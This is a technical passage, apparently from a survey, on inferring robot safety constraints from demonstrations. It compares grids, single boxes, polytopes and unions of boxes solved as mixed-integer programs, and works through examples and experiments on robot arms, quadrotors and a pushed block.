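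On a pendulum with 100 candidate constraints, refining the first grid from 100 to 400 cells made the results somewhat better and more stable, while refining it to 1,600 cells added little. A four-dimensional model of a person standing up used 2,500 cells for the dynamics, but the candidates were defined in only two of the dimensions. After five demonstrations, the two most likely cells closely matched the true constraint. The method gives no guaranteed sets.

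They suggest cells of varying size as future work, but their ranking would favor larger cells, which block more trajectories and so explain more of the demonstrator's detours. They recommend candidates of equal size for this reason.

The guarantee does not require uniform cells, because neither the one-pass test nor the original program uses a cell's shape or size. One could therefore start with large cells and split only those near the boundary, as a quadtree does in the plane, and the certificates would hold under the same conditions on alignment and sampling.

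*Inferring Obstacles and Path Validity from Visibility-Constrained Demonstrations* (Knuth, Chou and colleagues, 2020) uses cells that depend on the data. The demonstrator moves in the plane, sees only what is in its line of sight, and replans whenever new obstacles come into view. The method divides the plane along rays from the points where the demonstrator looked around, so that the cells show which areas can hide others from view.

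To test a new path, the method assumes that the path is free of obstacles and looks for sequences of cells where obstacles could explain the demonstration. It fills these cells completely, which makes every detour as long as possible. If the demonstrator would still have had a shorter alternative, no obstacle within those cells can explain its choice. If every sequence fails this way, the new path must be unsafe. The test resembles marking every undemonstrated cell unsafe, and it also gives a guarantee, provided that the obstacles consist of straight segments and each one touches a corner of the demonstrated path.

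In a simulated house, Knuth and colleagues tested 100 candidate paths at a time and repeated this 50 times. On average, they ruled out 64 paths as certainly unsafe and left 22 undecided. For the other 14, they found a possible arrangement of obstacles that would leave the path free, but only about 5 of these paths were safe in the actual house. The method never certifies a path as safe. A search that would eventually find such an arrangement whenever one exists is intractable, so they used a faster search that can miss one, in which case the path is left undecided.

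Uneven cells don't remove the dependence on dimension. Splitting a cell in half along every axis makes 2^n pieces, and a demonstrated state that certified the whole cell as safe now certifies only one piece. In six dimensions that is one piece in 64, so a finer grid has smaller errors at the boundary but needs far more data.

Merging interior cells removes a smaller share of the cells as the dimension grows. If an unsafe box is ten cells wide in every direction, 36 of its 100 cells in two dimensions touch the boundary, and a tree can merge the other 64. In six dimensions, 737,856 of the box's million cells touch the boundary, so merging the rest removes at most about a quarter of the cells.

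## A single box or polytope of known form

On a grid, any cell that no trajectory enters stays undecided, and in high dimensions trajectories miss nearly every cell. A learner that knows the shape of the constraint can do much better, because a few visited points then restrict the whole set.

Chou and colleagues illustrate this with an unsafe interval on a line whose two ends are unknown. Suppose demonstrations visit the points 2 and 7, and an unsafe trajectory has two states between them, at 4 and 5. The unsafe interval must contain 4 or 5. If it also contained 1, it would contain 2, which lies in between and is safe. So 1 is safe, and so is every other point below 2 or above 7.

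The points between 2 and 7 are all undecided, since the unsafe interval could be a short stretch around 4 or around 5, or it could fill nearly the whole gap. If another demonstration visits 4, the point 5 must be unsafe, and everything up to 4 is guaranteed safe. With a grid, 5 also turns out to be unsafe, but the unvisited points between 2 and 4 stay undecided.

This reasoning assumes there is only one interval. If there were a second obstacle at 0, the same reasoning would certify it as safe.

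### The polytope program

In more dimensions, the counterpart of an interval is a polytope, a region with flat faces. Chou and colleagues write it as the set of points k with H(θ)k ≤ h(θ). Each row describes one face, with H giving its direction and h its position. For a box in n dimensions, H contains no unknowns. Its first n rows select the coordinates and its last n rows select their negatives, so h holds the upper limits followed by the negated lower limits.

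If the polytope is the unsafe set, the learner has to solve this problem:

find θ, with a variable a (0 or 1) for each face at each demonstrated state and a variable b (0 or 1) for each state of each unsafe trajectory, such that

- Hⱼ(θ)k > hⱼ(θ) − M(1 − aⱼ) for each demonstrated state k and each face j,
- the sum of aⱼ over the faces is at least 1 for each demonstrated state,
- Hⱼ(θ)k ≤ hⱼ(θ) + M(1 − b) for each state k of an unsafe trajectory and each face j,
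- the sum of b over the states is at least 1 for each unsafe trajectory.

The first line requires a demonstrated state to be beyond face j if aⱼ is 1. If aⱼ is 0, the large constant M lowers the threshold so far that the condition always holds. The second line requires at least one aⱼ to be 1, because a point is outside a polytope if it is beyond any one face. For example, the point (3, 6) is both to the left of and above the box from (4, 3) to (6, 4), so the solver can set the variable for either the left or the top face to 1.

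A state is inside the polytope only if it satisfies the inequalities for all the faces, so in the third line one variable b enforces them all together. The fourth line requires at least one state of each unsafe trajectory to be in the polytope, without specifying which one.

The states k are known, and H and h depend linearly on θ, so every condition is linear in the unknowns. The problem is therefore a mixed-integer linear program, which standard solvers can handle.

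M has to be larger than any amount by which a state could miss a limit, so θ needs a bounded search range. For the arm, Chou and colleagues searched positions between −1.5 and 1.5 and angles between −π and π. Two angles in this range differ by at most 2π, about 6.3, so M = 7 is enough if the sampled poses stay in the range too. (The bound in their theorem uses the difference H(θ)k − h(θ) for every state. Their proof needs the opposite difference for demonstrated states, but for a box whose upper and lower limits have the same search range, the two give the same number.)

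In the arm and quadrotor experiments, the box is the safe set instead of the unsafe set. Demonstrated states must then satisfy every face constraint, which requires no 0-or-1 variables, and each unsafe trajectory must have at least one state beyond at least one face. This case does not need integer programming.

### When the safe set is a box

Let B be the smallest box around all the demonstrated points, which Haussler's single pass finds. The two facts below are not in the papers by Chou and colleagues, but the proofs are short.

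1. The guaranteed-safe set is exactly B. Every consistent safe box contains all the demonstrated points, so it contains B. B is also consistent itself. If S is any consistent safe box, each unsafe trajectory has a state outside S, and that state is outside B too, because B lies inside S.
2. A point k is guaranteed unsafe exactly when some unsafe trajectory lies wholly inside B(k), the smallest box around B and k. Any safe box that contains k and the demonstrations contains B(k). If a whole unsafe trajectory lies in B(k), it therefore lies in that safe box, which contradicts the data. If no unsafe trajectory does, B(k) is itself a consistent safe box, and it marks k safe.

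Both proofs assume that the data don't contradict each other. The learner can check this by confirming that no unsafe trajectory lies wholly inside B. Haussler's check was nearly the same, but used single points as negative examples instead of whole trajectories.

The tests need little memory or computation. For each unsafe trajectory, the learner only has to store the smallest and largest value of each coordinate, which is 12 numbers in six dimensions. With the 15,000 unsafe trajectories of the cup task, a query takes at most 180,000 comparisons.

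Suppose that a hand moves in a plane and has to stay in an unknown box. One demonstration visits (2, 1), (2, 3), (3, 4) and (5, 3), so B runs from 2 to 5 in the first coordinate and from 1 to 4 in the second. There are two cheaper trajectories with the same start and goal:

- P visits (2, 1), (4, 2), (6, 3) and (5, 3).
- Q visits (2, 1), (3, 5), (5.5, 4) and (5, 3).

| Query | Smallest box around B and the query | Result |
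|---|---|---|
| (4, 1) | B itself | guaranteed safe |
| (6, −20) | 2 to 6, −20 to 4 | guaranteed unsafe, contains all of P |
| (5.5, 5) | 2 to 5.5, 1 to 5 | guaranteed unsafe, contains all of Q |
| (5.5, 4) | 2 to 5.5, 1 to 4 | undecided, contains neither P nor Q |

The point (5.5, 5) is guaranteed unsafe even though no trajectory visits it. At least one of (3, 5) and (5.5, 4) is unsafe, and a safe box that contained (5.5, 5) would have to contain both. The data don't show which of the two is unsafe, so (5.5, 4) stays undecided even though it lies on an unsafe trajectory. A grid would certify nothing as unsafe here, because each of the two trajectories has two states that the demonstration didn't visit.

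The unsafe trajectory P leaves B only on the right, so it certifies that every point from 6 rightward is unsafe, at any height. Q leaves B on the right and at the top, so it certifies only the corner region to the right of 5.5 and above 5. An unsafe trajectory that left B on both the left and the right would certify nothing, because extending B to include a single point cannot stretch it in both directions.

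When the safe set is a box, some problems also produce no unsafe trajectories. If the objective were the length of the hand's path in the plane and the hand could move freely, the best route between two safe points would be a straight line, which never leaves a box. The learner would then find no better trajectories. It finds them in the cup task because the objective there is distance in joint space.

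The only property of boxes the proofs use is that the overlap of two boxes is again a box, so any group of points has a smallest box around it. Families of sets with this property are called intersection-closed. Polytopes whose face directions are fixed beforehand form such a family, and so do all convex sets. The smallest convex set around some points is their convex hull, and a small linear program can check whether a state lies in it.

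Two discs can overlap in a lens, which isn't an ellipsoid, and two triangles can overlap in a hexagon, so for ellipsoids and triangles the learner has to go back to a solver. *DEMONSTRATE*, which suggests half-spaces and ellipsoids as shapes, uses a solver that combines logical choices with convex optimization. Its experiments measure how often the robot arm completed its tasks, but not how close the learned constraint came to the true one. Collisions caused 0 to 10% of runs to fail, depending on the task.

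### When the unsafe set is a box

When the unsafe set is the box, an unsafe trajectory shows only that at least one of its states is inside. Learning from this kind of data is called multiple-instance learning. *Learning Theory for Distribution Regression* (2014) describes the original version, which Dietterich and colleagues posed in 1997 for drug discovery. A molecule has many configurations, and it binds to a target if at least one of them falls in a fixed but unknown rectangle. The learner sees whether the molecule binds but not which configuration is responsible. An unsafe trajectory corresponds to a molecule that binds, and a demonstration to one that doesn't.

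These labels can be very weak. *Multi-Instance Learning with Any Hypothesis Class* (2011) gives an example in which every group contains one positive and one negative instance. All groups are then positive, so their labels don't distinguish the two kinds of instance. A robot with only unsafe trajectories would be in a similar position, because each trajectory starts and ends at a safe state. The demonstrations help because they label individual states as safe.

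*Multi-Instance Multi-Label Learning* (2008) reports that Long and Tan proved rectangles learnable if the instances in each group are independent draws from a product distribution. It also describes Blum and Kalai's reduction of the problem to ordinary learning with one-sided label errors. *Multi-Instance Learning with Any Hypothesis Class* extends this idea to an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the group size.

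Under these results, the learner will probably find a rule with few errors on new groups of the same kind. But that doesn't give a robot a certificate, which requires knowing where all the consistent boxes agree. The states of a trajectory also aren't independent, since each is one step from the last.

The following simple description of the consistent boxes is again not in Chou and colleagues. Suppose we pick one state from each unsafe trajectory and draw the smallest box around the picks. If this box contains a demonstrated state, no consistent box contains those picks. Otherwise the box is consistent, and we call the set of picks valid. The guaranteed-unsafe set is the intersection of the smallest boxes around all valid sets of picks. A point is guaranteed safe if, for every valid set of picks, the smallest box around the picks and the point contains a demonstrated state.

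For example, suppose that demonstrations visit (3, 6) and (7, 2), and that each of two unsafe trajectories has two states that no demonstration visited. For one trajectory these are (4, 3) and (5, 2), and for the other they are (6, 4) and (2, 7). There are four ways to pick:

| Picks | Smallest box | Valid? |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) and (6, 4) | 4 to 6, 3 to 4 | yes |
| (5, 2) and (6, 4) | 5 to 6, 2 to 4 | yes |
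| (4, 3) and (2, 7) | 2 to 4, 3 to 7 | no, contains (3, 6) |
| (5, 2) and (2, 7) | 2 to 5, 2 to 7 | no, contains (3, 6) |

The two valid boxes overlap in the square where the first coordinate runs from 5 to 6 and the second from 3 to 4. This square is guaranteed unsafe, although only its corner (6, 4) appears in the data. The point (2, 7) is guaranteed safe, even though it lies on an unsafe trajectory. Any consistent box has to contain (6, 4), and a box containing both points would also contain the safe point (3, 6). By the same argument, every point with a first coordinate of at most 3 and a second of at least 6 is safe, as is every point with a first coordinate of at least 7 and a second of at most 2.

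Checking every combination quickly becomes impossible. Twenty unsafe trajectories with four open states each give 4^20 combinations, more than a trillion. The program therefore needs 0-or-1 variables here. A solver can often skip most combinations, because a single conflict, such as the one between (2, 7) and (6, 4), rules out many at once. But no simple pass over the data can replace the solver.

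A practically useful exception occurs when each unsafe trajectory has only one state that no demonstration visited, because that state must be unsafe. The guaranteed-unsafe set is then the smallest box containing those states, and a point is guaranteed safe exactly when expanding that box to include it would also include a demonstrated state. Sampling trajectories that differ from a demonstration at one waypoint produces such data, so it makes the problem easier to solve as well as better determined.

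Assuming the obstacle is a box can also let a robot learn more of it. On a grid, demonstrations could certify states in at most 44% of the square obstacle with sides of 4. With a box, certified states near the four sides are enough to certify everything between them. Chou and colleagues prove more generally that the learner can certify only what the outer shell and the parameterization together imply, which for a box can be the whole obstacle.

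### Finding the corners

Motion planning requires whole regions, not just answers about single points. Chou and colleagues use the fact that when the unsafe set is a box, the guaranteed-unsafe set is an intersection of boxes and therefore also a box. Starting from one point known to be in the guaranteed-unsafe set, the learner runs a binary search in both directions along each axis to find where the consistency test result changes, which takes 2n searches in n dimensions.

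With the arm's search ranges, finding each limit to within 0.001 would take 12 or 13 tests, or about 150 for all twelve limits, far fewer than the million needed to test every cell of a coarse grid. If the safe set is the box, the search would only return B, which the learner can get directly from the demonstrations.

The guaranteed-safe set is harder to describe. A point is guaranteed safe if it lies outside every consistent unsafe box, so this set is the complement of a union of boxes, and that union need not be a box itself. Chou and colleagues compute only part of the set. Starting from a guaranteed-unsafe point, they search in both directions along each of the n axes until they reach guaranteed-safe points, then draw the smallest box around the resulting 2n points. Everything outside that box is guaranteed safe. This works because every consistent box contains the starting point, so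 the searches find how far any of those boxes reaches along each axis.

(Both papers print the formula for this set as the complement of the *intersection* of the unsafe sets. It should be the union, as in the example they give with it. The printed version would certify undecided points as safe.)

The method can miss much of the region that is guaranteed safe. In the example above, the valid box from 4 to 6 horizontally and 3 to 4 vertically can stretch left or right forever without touching a demonstrated state, and the other valid box can stretch up or down. The smallest box around all consistent boxes is therefore the whole plane, so the method certifies nothing, although the two corner regions are guaranteed safe. One more demonstrated state at (3, 3.5), directly to the left of the guaranteed-unsafe square, would stop every consistent box there and make everything from 3 leftward safe,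 at any height. The most useful demonstrations therefore pass directly beside each face of the obstacle.

If the unsafe set is convex but has some other shape, the convex hull of any points guaranteed to be unsafe is also guaranteed to be unsafe. Chou and colleagues use this hull as a partial answer because computing the whole guaranteed unsafe set is hard.

### The arm and the quadrotor

Chou and colleagues tested single boxes on three systems. They ran the arm experiment twice, with computed and with human demonstrations.

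| | Arm, computed | Arm, human | Quadrotor | Pushed block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown set | safe box | safe box | safe box | unsafe box |
| Dimension n | 6 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Demonstrations | 7 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Time steps in each | 6 | 10 | 25 | 40 |
| Certified labels | all correct | unsafe set slightly too large | all correct | all correct |

The computed demonstrations are the seven motions of the cup task, for which an optimizer minimized the sum of squared steps in joint space. The position box measured about 1.0 by 1.4 by 1.0. (The longer article gives the two tilt limits as 3 degrees either way and the conference paper as 1.5. The smaller value seems to be the right one, because the axes in the article's plots end at about 2.3 degrees.)

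With the smaller limits, the safe box fills only about four millionths of the search range. A learner that called everything unsafe would be right almost everywhere, so the share of the unsafe set that a learner finds is a poor measure. Chou and colleagues instead compare the true safe set with everything the learner has not certified as unsafe. This comparison changes more smoothly as demonstrations are added.

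After seven demonstrations, the guaranteed-safe set matched the true safe set exactly. Since the guaranteed-safe set is the box around the demonstrated points, the 42 demonstrated states together must have reached every limit. The guaranteed-unsafe set nearly matched the true unsafe set, with a gap along one of the two tilt angles. By the test above, a gap on one side means that no sampled trajectory overshot only that side by a small enough amount.

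The motions a person recorded in virtual reality had different true limits, with about 7 degrees for the two tilt angles. Nobody knew exactly how far from optimal these motions were, so Chou and colleagues let the program ignore some trajectories and also treated a trajectory as unsafe only if its cost was less than 90% of the demonstration's.

The learned unsafe set was too large, mainly along the angle that had no limit. While the demonstrations covered only part of that angle's range, a trajectory with a lower objective value could count as evidence for a limit on it, even if the trajectory was safe or broke a limit only between two samples. The fifth demonstration took the angle close to −π and π, and most of the error disappeared.

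The guaranteed-safe set stayed inside the true safe set throughout. Chou and colleagues note that this holds for all box parameterizations. It holds because the guaranteed-safe set is B, which depends only on the demonstrated points. If those points are safe and the true safe set is a box, B is safe even if the unsafe trajectories contain mistakes. This guarantee is therefore more robust than the general theorem, which requires the true parameter to fit all the data.

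The quadrotor has to fly around a known cube while keeping each of its three angular velocities within ±0.006. Its cost penalizes changes in position and in angular velocity. The learner recovered both the safe set and the unsafe set exactly from two flights. The tight limits probably helped, because one time step at full torque changes the three velocities by about 0.016, 0.08 and 0.027, so almost any turn reaches a limit.

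In the last experiment, a robot arm pushed a block whose center had to avoid a box in the plane. Chou and colleagues had only a simulator, not equations, for the block's motion, and they couldn't resample short pieces of a demonstration because the arm had too little control over the block. The unsafe trajectories were therefore long, with many states that might be the unsafe one. Knowing the constraint's shape was still enough for the guaranteed sets to match the true ones well after two demonstrations.

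They chose the demonstrations in these experiments to be informative. A demonstration that stays far from every limit adds little to B and yields few lower-cost trajectories. Qiu and colleagues automate the choice by drawing a line through a point they expect to be unsafe and placing the start and goal on either side of it, as close as a safety margin allows. The shortest path between them would go through the point, so the demonstrator has to pass close to the obstacle.

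### Comparison with a neural network

In each experiment, Chou and colleagues also trained a neural network on the same safe and unsafe trajectories (70,000 for the computed arm motions) and then used it to classify single states. For the arm and the quadrotor, the network included a recurrent layer, which can process trajectories of different lengths. They repeated the training with ten random seeds.

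Chou and colleagues say the network made errors on the arm, and lost accuracy after some added demonstrations, because it settled on a single constraint that roughly fits the data. The network did better on the human arm motions than on the computed ones because the human motions were further from optimal, which left more trajectories with a lower objective value to sample. It did worse on the quadrotor, whose dynamics allow fewer such trajectories. It also did poorly on the pushed block, where it didn't capture that only one state of a long trajectory needs to be unsafe.

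The comparison favors the boxes in some ways. The program was given the constraint's form, a box, and the network wasn't, so the results partly measure the value of that information. A single box fitted to the data would have been a fairer baseline. The tests also covered only points in the guaranteed sets, which leaves out every point the program does not classify.

The two accuracies are also different ratios. For the program, Chou and colleagues report the share of the certified volume that is labeled correctly. For the network, they report the share of truly safe test points that it labels safe and the share of truly unsafe points that it labels unsafe, so a network that labeled everything safe would score perfectly on the safe points. The program's scores would be perfect under either definition, so it still does better than the network, but the size of the gap is hard to interpret.

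A known shape also helps newer methods, even those that return only one constraint. Zhang and colleagues fitted constraints with a single unknown number, using one expert trajectory for each simulated robot and dynamics learned from that trajectory. Their mixed-integer program uses optimality conditions instead of unsafe trajectories. It recovered a quadcopter's limit of 64 exactly and estimated −2.98 for a running robot whose true limit was −3.

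A four-legged robot had to stay on the near side of a wall at −3, but the program put the wall at −2.05. Zhang and colleagues connect this error to a demonstration that fits the optimality conditions less well. The program only accepts limits that every demonstrated state respects, so the robot in the demonstration can't have gone past −2.05. The guaranteed-safe set from that demonstration would also have stopped at or before −2.05, but the stretch between there and the wall would have counted as undecided instead of unsafe.

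## Unions of boxes when the shape is unknown

No single box describes an L-shaped table or a U-shaped wall, but enough boxes can approximate any shape, since every open set is a countable union of open boxes. When the shape is unknown, a learner can therefore use a union of boxes, as long as it has some way to choose how many.

### Adding boxes until the data fit

With N boxes, θ holds N sets of limits, and the learner has to solve this problem:

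find N boxes such that

- every demonstrated state lies outside all N boxes,
- every unsafe trajectory has at least one state in at least one of the boxes.

Chou and colleagues choose the number of boxes, N, by trial. They run the consistency test with one box, then two, then three, and stop at the first number of boxes that can fit the data. Let N₀ be that number, and let N\* be the smallest number of boxes that together make up the true unsafe set.

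N₀ can't exceed N\*, because the N\* true boxes fit the data, but it can be smaller. An unsafe trajectory that the current boxes can't reach raises the count, and so does a demonstrated state in a gap that one box would otherwise cover. An obstacle that never got in a demonstrator's way provides neither kind of evidence. Chou and colleagues conclude that data alone can never give an upper bound on N\*, since demonstrations may have missed some part of the constraint.

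Even the lower bound requires the solver to prove that each smaller number of boxes fails. If the solver runs out of time with two boxes and the learner moves on to three, three may be more than necessary.

Growing the family also hides bad data. With a single box, an empty consistent set F is a sign that something is wrong, but the growth method always responds to it by enlarging the family. If the demonstrator was less efficient than δ allows, the learner can label a harmless trajectory unsafe. An extra box over one of that trajectory's undemonstrated states then fits the label, and the learner infers an obstacle that doesn't exist. If boxes can be arbitrarily small, the method fails to find a fit only when demonstrations have visited every state of some trajectory labeled unsafe.

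### Too few boxes

Chou and colleagues prove that if N₀ is smaller than N\*, the guaranteed sets may contain mislabeled points. Their counterexample models two obstacles with a single box. For example, suppose the obstacles are squares from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and from (3, 3) to (4, 4), and the data show that the corners (1, 1) and (3, 3) are unsafe. Every box that contains both corners also contains (2, 2), so the learner certifies that point as unsafe even though it is in open space. A demonstration through (2, 2) would rule out a single box, but until then one box fits the data and the method does not add a second.

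That error only makes the robot miss a shortcut, but the opposite error can cause a collision. In an earlier example, assuming a single box let the learner certify (8, 7) as safe from one unsafe point and one safe point. If a second obstacle covers (8, 7) and no demonstrator had to avoid it, one box still fits all the data, so the learner wrongly certifies (8, 7) as safe.

Chou and colleagues' work on planning with uncertain constraints includes an example of this problem. Two demonstrations had partly revealed a shelf, which the learner represented as one box with six parameters. A robot arm swung around the uncertain region and hit an unmodeled box on the lower shelf. Its contact sensor showed only that some point on the hand was touching something, so the learner added 300 points on the hand as a group with at least one unsafe member. No single box could fit this group as well as the demonstrations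 and the free space the arm had just crossed.

The learner then switched to two boxes, with twelve parameters, and the arm reached its goal. Its total path cost was 8.19 radians, compared with 18.24 for a version without the demonstrations and boxes. Adding boxes is a good way to recover from a surprise, but here the evidence for the second box was the collision.

Chou and colleagues also claim that even if N₀ boxes are too few to represent the true unsafe set, each of them touches it. They argue that if a box touched no real obstacle, the learner could delete it and the remaining N₀ − 1 boxes would still fit, which contradicts the choice of N₀ as the smallest number that fits.

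The argument has a gap, because the deleted box may have been the only one that accounted for some unsafe trajectory. Suppose demonstrations on a line visit 2 and 7, and an unsafe trajectory has two other states, at 4 and 5. The true obstacles run from 3.5 to 4.5 and from 9 to 10, and no trajectory has come near the second. A single interval is enough to fit the data, so N₀ is 1. The interval from 4.9 to 5.1 fits, but it touches neither obstacle.

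It does follow that each box contains a state of some unsafe trajectory that no other box reaches. If every unsafe trajectory has only one undemonstrated state, that state is truly unsafe and the original claim holds. This is another reason to sample trajectories that differ from a demonstration at a single waypoint.

### Too many boxes

The guarantees hold if the learner allows at least N\* boxes. The extra boxes can be empty, so the true unsafe set is in the family and the usual proof applies. For example, someone who knows that a room contains at most ten box-shaped pieces of furniture could set N to 10 and get correct certificates.

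Chou and colleagues note that the guaranteed sets may then be small, but they don't work out how small. If N₀ boxes fit the data, the learner allows one more, and boxes can be arbitrarily small, then no point that the demonstrations left unvisited is guaranteed safe. For any such point k, some small box around k contains none of the finitely many demonstrated states. Adding that box to the N₀ boxes gives a union that still fits the data and marks k unsafe.

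Allowing even one box more than N₀ therefore reduces the guaranteed-safe set to the demonstrated states, which have no volume. The learner can certify safe space between or beyond the demonstrations only if it allows exactly N₀ boxes, and Theorem 1 applies to that space only if N₀ = N\*. With a loose upper bound on N\*, the certificates are correct but cover only the demonstrated states. Even knowing N\* exactly doesn't help until the demonstrations have ruled out every union of N\* − 1 boxes.

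The guaranteed-unsafe set also loses all its volume if one box fits the data but the learner allows two. For any point k inside the box, the box can be split in two, with a thin gap around k's first coordinate. If no sampled state has exactly that coordinate, the gap can be thin enough that the two pieces contain the same sampled states as the original box, so they fit the data equally well. But k is now in the gap, so it isn't guaranteed unsafe. Only points that share their first coordinate with a sampled state can stay guaranteed unsafe, and these have no volume.

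If N₀ boxes fit, allowing 2N₀ has the same effect, because the learner can cut every box in two at k. With one box for each unsafe trajectory, the learner can certify a state as unsafe only if it is the one undemonstrated state on some unsafe trajectory, which is the same rule as for a grid with infinitely small cells.

The later paper *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) shows the same effect. It replaces sampled unsafe trajectories with equations that every locally optimal motion satisfies. In one planar example, two horizontal line segments of zero height could explain the demonstrations. With a single box, the learner recovered the safe and unsafe sets exactly, because one box has to account for everything the two segments explain. With two boxes, each could shrink to a segment, and the space between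 them would be undecided.

### A minimum box size

Real obstacles are rarely tiny, so the learner can require every box to be at least some width w in every direction. In the plane, a box that covers k must then contain a square of side w that also covers k. If every such square contains a demonstrated state, no allowed box can cover k, and k is guaranteed safe however many boxes the learner uses.

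Suppose the minimum width w is 1.25 and demonstrations visit the four corners of the unit square. Any interval of length 1.25 that includes a number from 0 to 1 must also include 0 or 1. This holds in both coordinates, so any allowed box reaching into the square contains one of its corners, and the four demonstrated states certify the whole square as safe. Without the minimum width, and with a spare box, the demonstrations would certify only those four states. If the corners were 1.3 apart, a box could fit between them, and a spare box would leave the middle undecided.

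The minimum side length w also restores part of the set that can be certified unsafe. Suppose the data show that (4, 4) is unsafe, and demonstrations visit (3.5, 4) and (4, 3.5). Any box that contains (4, 4) must then have its left edge to the right of 3.5 and its bottom edge above 3.5. If w = 1.25, its right and top edges lie past 4.75, so the square from 4 to 4.75 in each coordinate is certified unsafe.

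This kind of certificate needs no bound on the number of boxes. If the true unsafe set is a union of boxes at least w wide, even infinitely many, any unsafe point lies in a square of side w that is entirely unsafe. That square can't contain a demonstrated state, so the learner never certifies an unsafe point as safe. (Empty spare boxes are no longer allowed, but each one can duplicate a true box, so the guarantee for too many boxes also holds.)

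The number of demonstrated states needed to certify a point grows quickly with the dimension. In the plane, a point k is the corner of four squares of side w, one in each diagonal direction, and each square must contain a demonstrated state. A state that differs from k in both coordinates lies in only one of these squares, so a typical point requires at least four states. In n dimensions it requires at least 2ⁿ, which is 64 in six dimensions, more than the 42 demonstrated states in the cup task.

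The minimum can't come from the data. A table leg narrower than w may never affect a demonstration, and the learner could then certify the space the leg occupies as safe. Knowledge of the environment can justify a minimum in some places, such as a warehouse that contains only pallets and shelving.

The robot's size can be a better justification. Suppose a square robot of side w moves in the plane without rotating, and the constraint space is the position of its center. A very thin post rules out every center within w/2 of it in both coordinates, which is a square of side w. An obstacle of any shape, including a slanted wall, rules out a union of such squares, so the assumption holds exactly.

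For a round robot, the positions ruled out by a post form a disc, which is not a union of squares of any fixed size. If w is the side of the largest square that fits inside the robot, a certificate for k shows only that this square is clear of obstacles when the robot's center is at k. The robot's rim could still hit something, so the learner would have to add a margin. No comparable argument gives a minimum width for angles or velocities.

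Requiring a minimum thickness could also help when the evidence is weak. In another planar example from Chou and colleagues, the learner considered only single boxes, but a horizontal line with no height was enough to make both demonstrations locally optimal, so the learner certified no area as safe or unsafe. A minimum thickness would rule out that line.

### The U and the diagonal bar

Chou and colleagues tested the growth method on two obstacles in the plane: the U-shaped obstacle from their grid experiments, which takes three boxes, and a diagonal bar shaped like the letter I, which no finite number of axis-aligned boxes can describe exactly. In both cases the cost was the sum of squared step lengths, and they used the smallest number of boxes that fit.

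| | U, chosen demonstrations | U, random demonstrations | Diagonal bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 6 | 35 | 4 |
| Longest step | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Unsafe trajectories kept per piece of demonstration | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| Trajectories used to train the neural network | 7,800 | 10,100 | 2,000 |
| Minimum box size | none given | none given | 1.25 × 1.25 |

For the U, two boxes were enough to fit the first two demonstrations. Two boxes can't form a U, and the fits covered some open space as well, so part of the guaranteed-unsafe set was wrong and accuracy fell. The third demonstration ruled out two boxes. With three, the errors disappeared, but coverage fell, because many more unions of three boxes fit the data. (Chou and colleagues measure coverage as the area shared by the certified set and the true set, divided by the area that at least one of them covers.)

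From then on the family matched the true shape and the guarantee applied, although the learner could not have known this from the data. Using three boxes from the start would have prevented the errors after the second demonstration. But two boxes still fit at that point, so by the spare-box argument the learner could have certified no safe space beyond the demonstrated states. In their longer article, Chou and colleagues assume three boxes from the start and list the need for a known, fairly simple parameterization as a limitation.

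After all six demonstrations, a single fit with three boxes matched the U exactly, but the guaranteed-unsafe set still didn't cover the whole U. With steps of at most 0.5, additional demonstrations might not have filled the gap.

The diagonal bar needed 3, 5, 6 and 6 boxes for one, two, three and four demonstrations. The true number is infinite, so the repeated 6 is not convergence, and the guarantee does not apply at any finite count. Chou and colleagues argue that N₀ approaches N\* as demonstrations cover the space, which makes the certificates correct in the limit. For this obstacle, the number of boxes would have to grow without bound.

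The minimum size of 1.25 appears only in the list of experimental settings, with no reason given. A square of that size fits inside a bar at 45 degrees only if the bar is at least 1.77 thick. A thinner bar would break the assumption that makes a minimum size safe.

They approximated the guaranteed sets for the bar by running volume extraction at random points, and a single fit with six boxes came close to the true shape. They expect more data would close the remaining gap.

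On both obstacles, the boxes covered far more of the safe and unsafe sets than the grid did. The grid also mislabeled some safe space around the bar as unsafe, because the bar's slanted edges don't line up with the grid cells.

The neural network did worse than the boxes on the U, where it misclassified some of the corners, but on the bar the two were about equally accurate. Chou and colleagues give two reasons for the similar accuracy on the bar. Straight-sided boxes fit a slanted edge poorly, while the network isn't tied to any particular shape. The problem is also easy to sample, since it has only two dimensions and the robot can move in any direction, so the network is trained on unsafe trajectories almost everywhere that matters.

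Another test replaced the hand-picked demonstrations with paths between 35 random pairs of start and goal positions around the U, excluding positions inside it. Coverage grew more slowly than before. Final coverage was higher for the safe set, because the random paths visited much of the open space, and lower for the unsafe set, because many paths never came near the obstacle. The boxes' accuracy hardly changed. The network fell further behind on safe states, partly because the larger guaranteed-safe set enlarged the test region.

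The growth method has also worked with more parameters. Chou and colleagues applied it to a simulated quadrotor that carried a payload between two buildings. The learner had to find limits on position, orientation, angular velocity and control effort, starting with one box for each constraint. When no fit existed, it added a second box for position, for a total of 23 unknown parameters. Six demonstrations were enough to plan new safe flights. Chou and colleagues note that the problems with having too few boxes also apply to this version.

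Two methods from 2025 avoid counting boxes but rely on other assumptions. *DEMONSTRATE* fits the parameters of a constraint whose form someone has chosen beforehand, so the chosen form must have the right complexity. Qiu and colleagues represent the constraint with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a prediction and an uncertainty at every point. This can represent curved and irregular shapes without a fixed number of pieces, but it gives no certificates. Gaussian processes also usually assume a length scale, which controls how quickly the constraint can change between data points, much as w controls how small an obstacle can be.

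## How the mixed-integer programs grow

Each box added to a union gives the solver more choices, which the programs represent as 0-or-1 variables. The number of these variables depends on both the data and the shape of the constraint.

### Counting the choices

In the polytope program, each demonstrated state needs one variable per face, and each state on an unsafe trajectory needs one per box. If the box is the safe set, only the states on unsafe trajectories need variables, but each needs 2n, one for every face through which it could leave the box.

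| Family | Variables per demonstrated state | Variables per state on an unsafe trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| Grid (one variable per cell) | 0 | 0 |
| One unsafe polytope with f faces | f | 1 |
| One unsafe box | 2n | 1 |
| N unsafe boxes | 2nN | N |
| One safe box | 0 | 2n |

In the cup task, the safe set is a box with 12 faces, and Chou and colleagues used 15,000 unsafe trajectories of six states each. The start and goal are safe, which leaves four states per trajectory that could be unsafe. The full program therefore has 15,000 × 4 × 12 = 720,000 variables. If the box were an obstacle in the same space, the same amount of data would need only 60,504 variables, 504 of them for the 42 demonstrated states.

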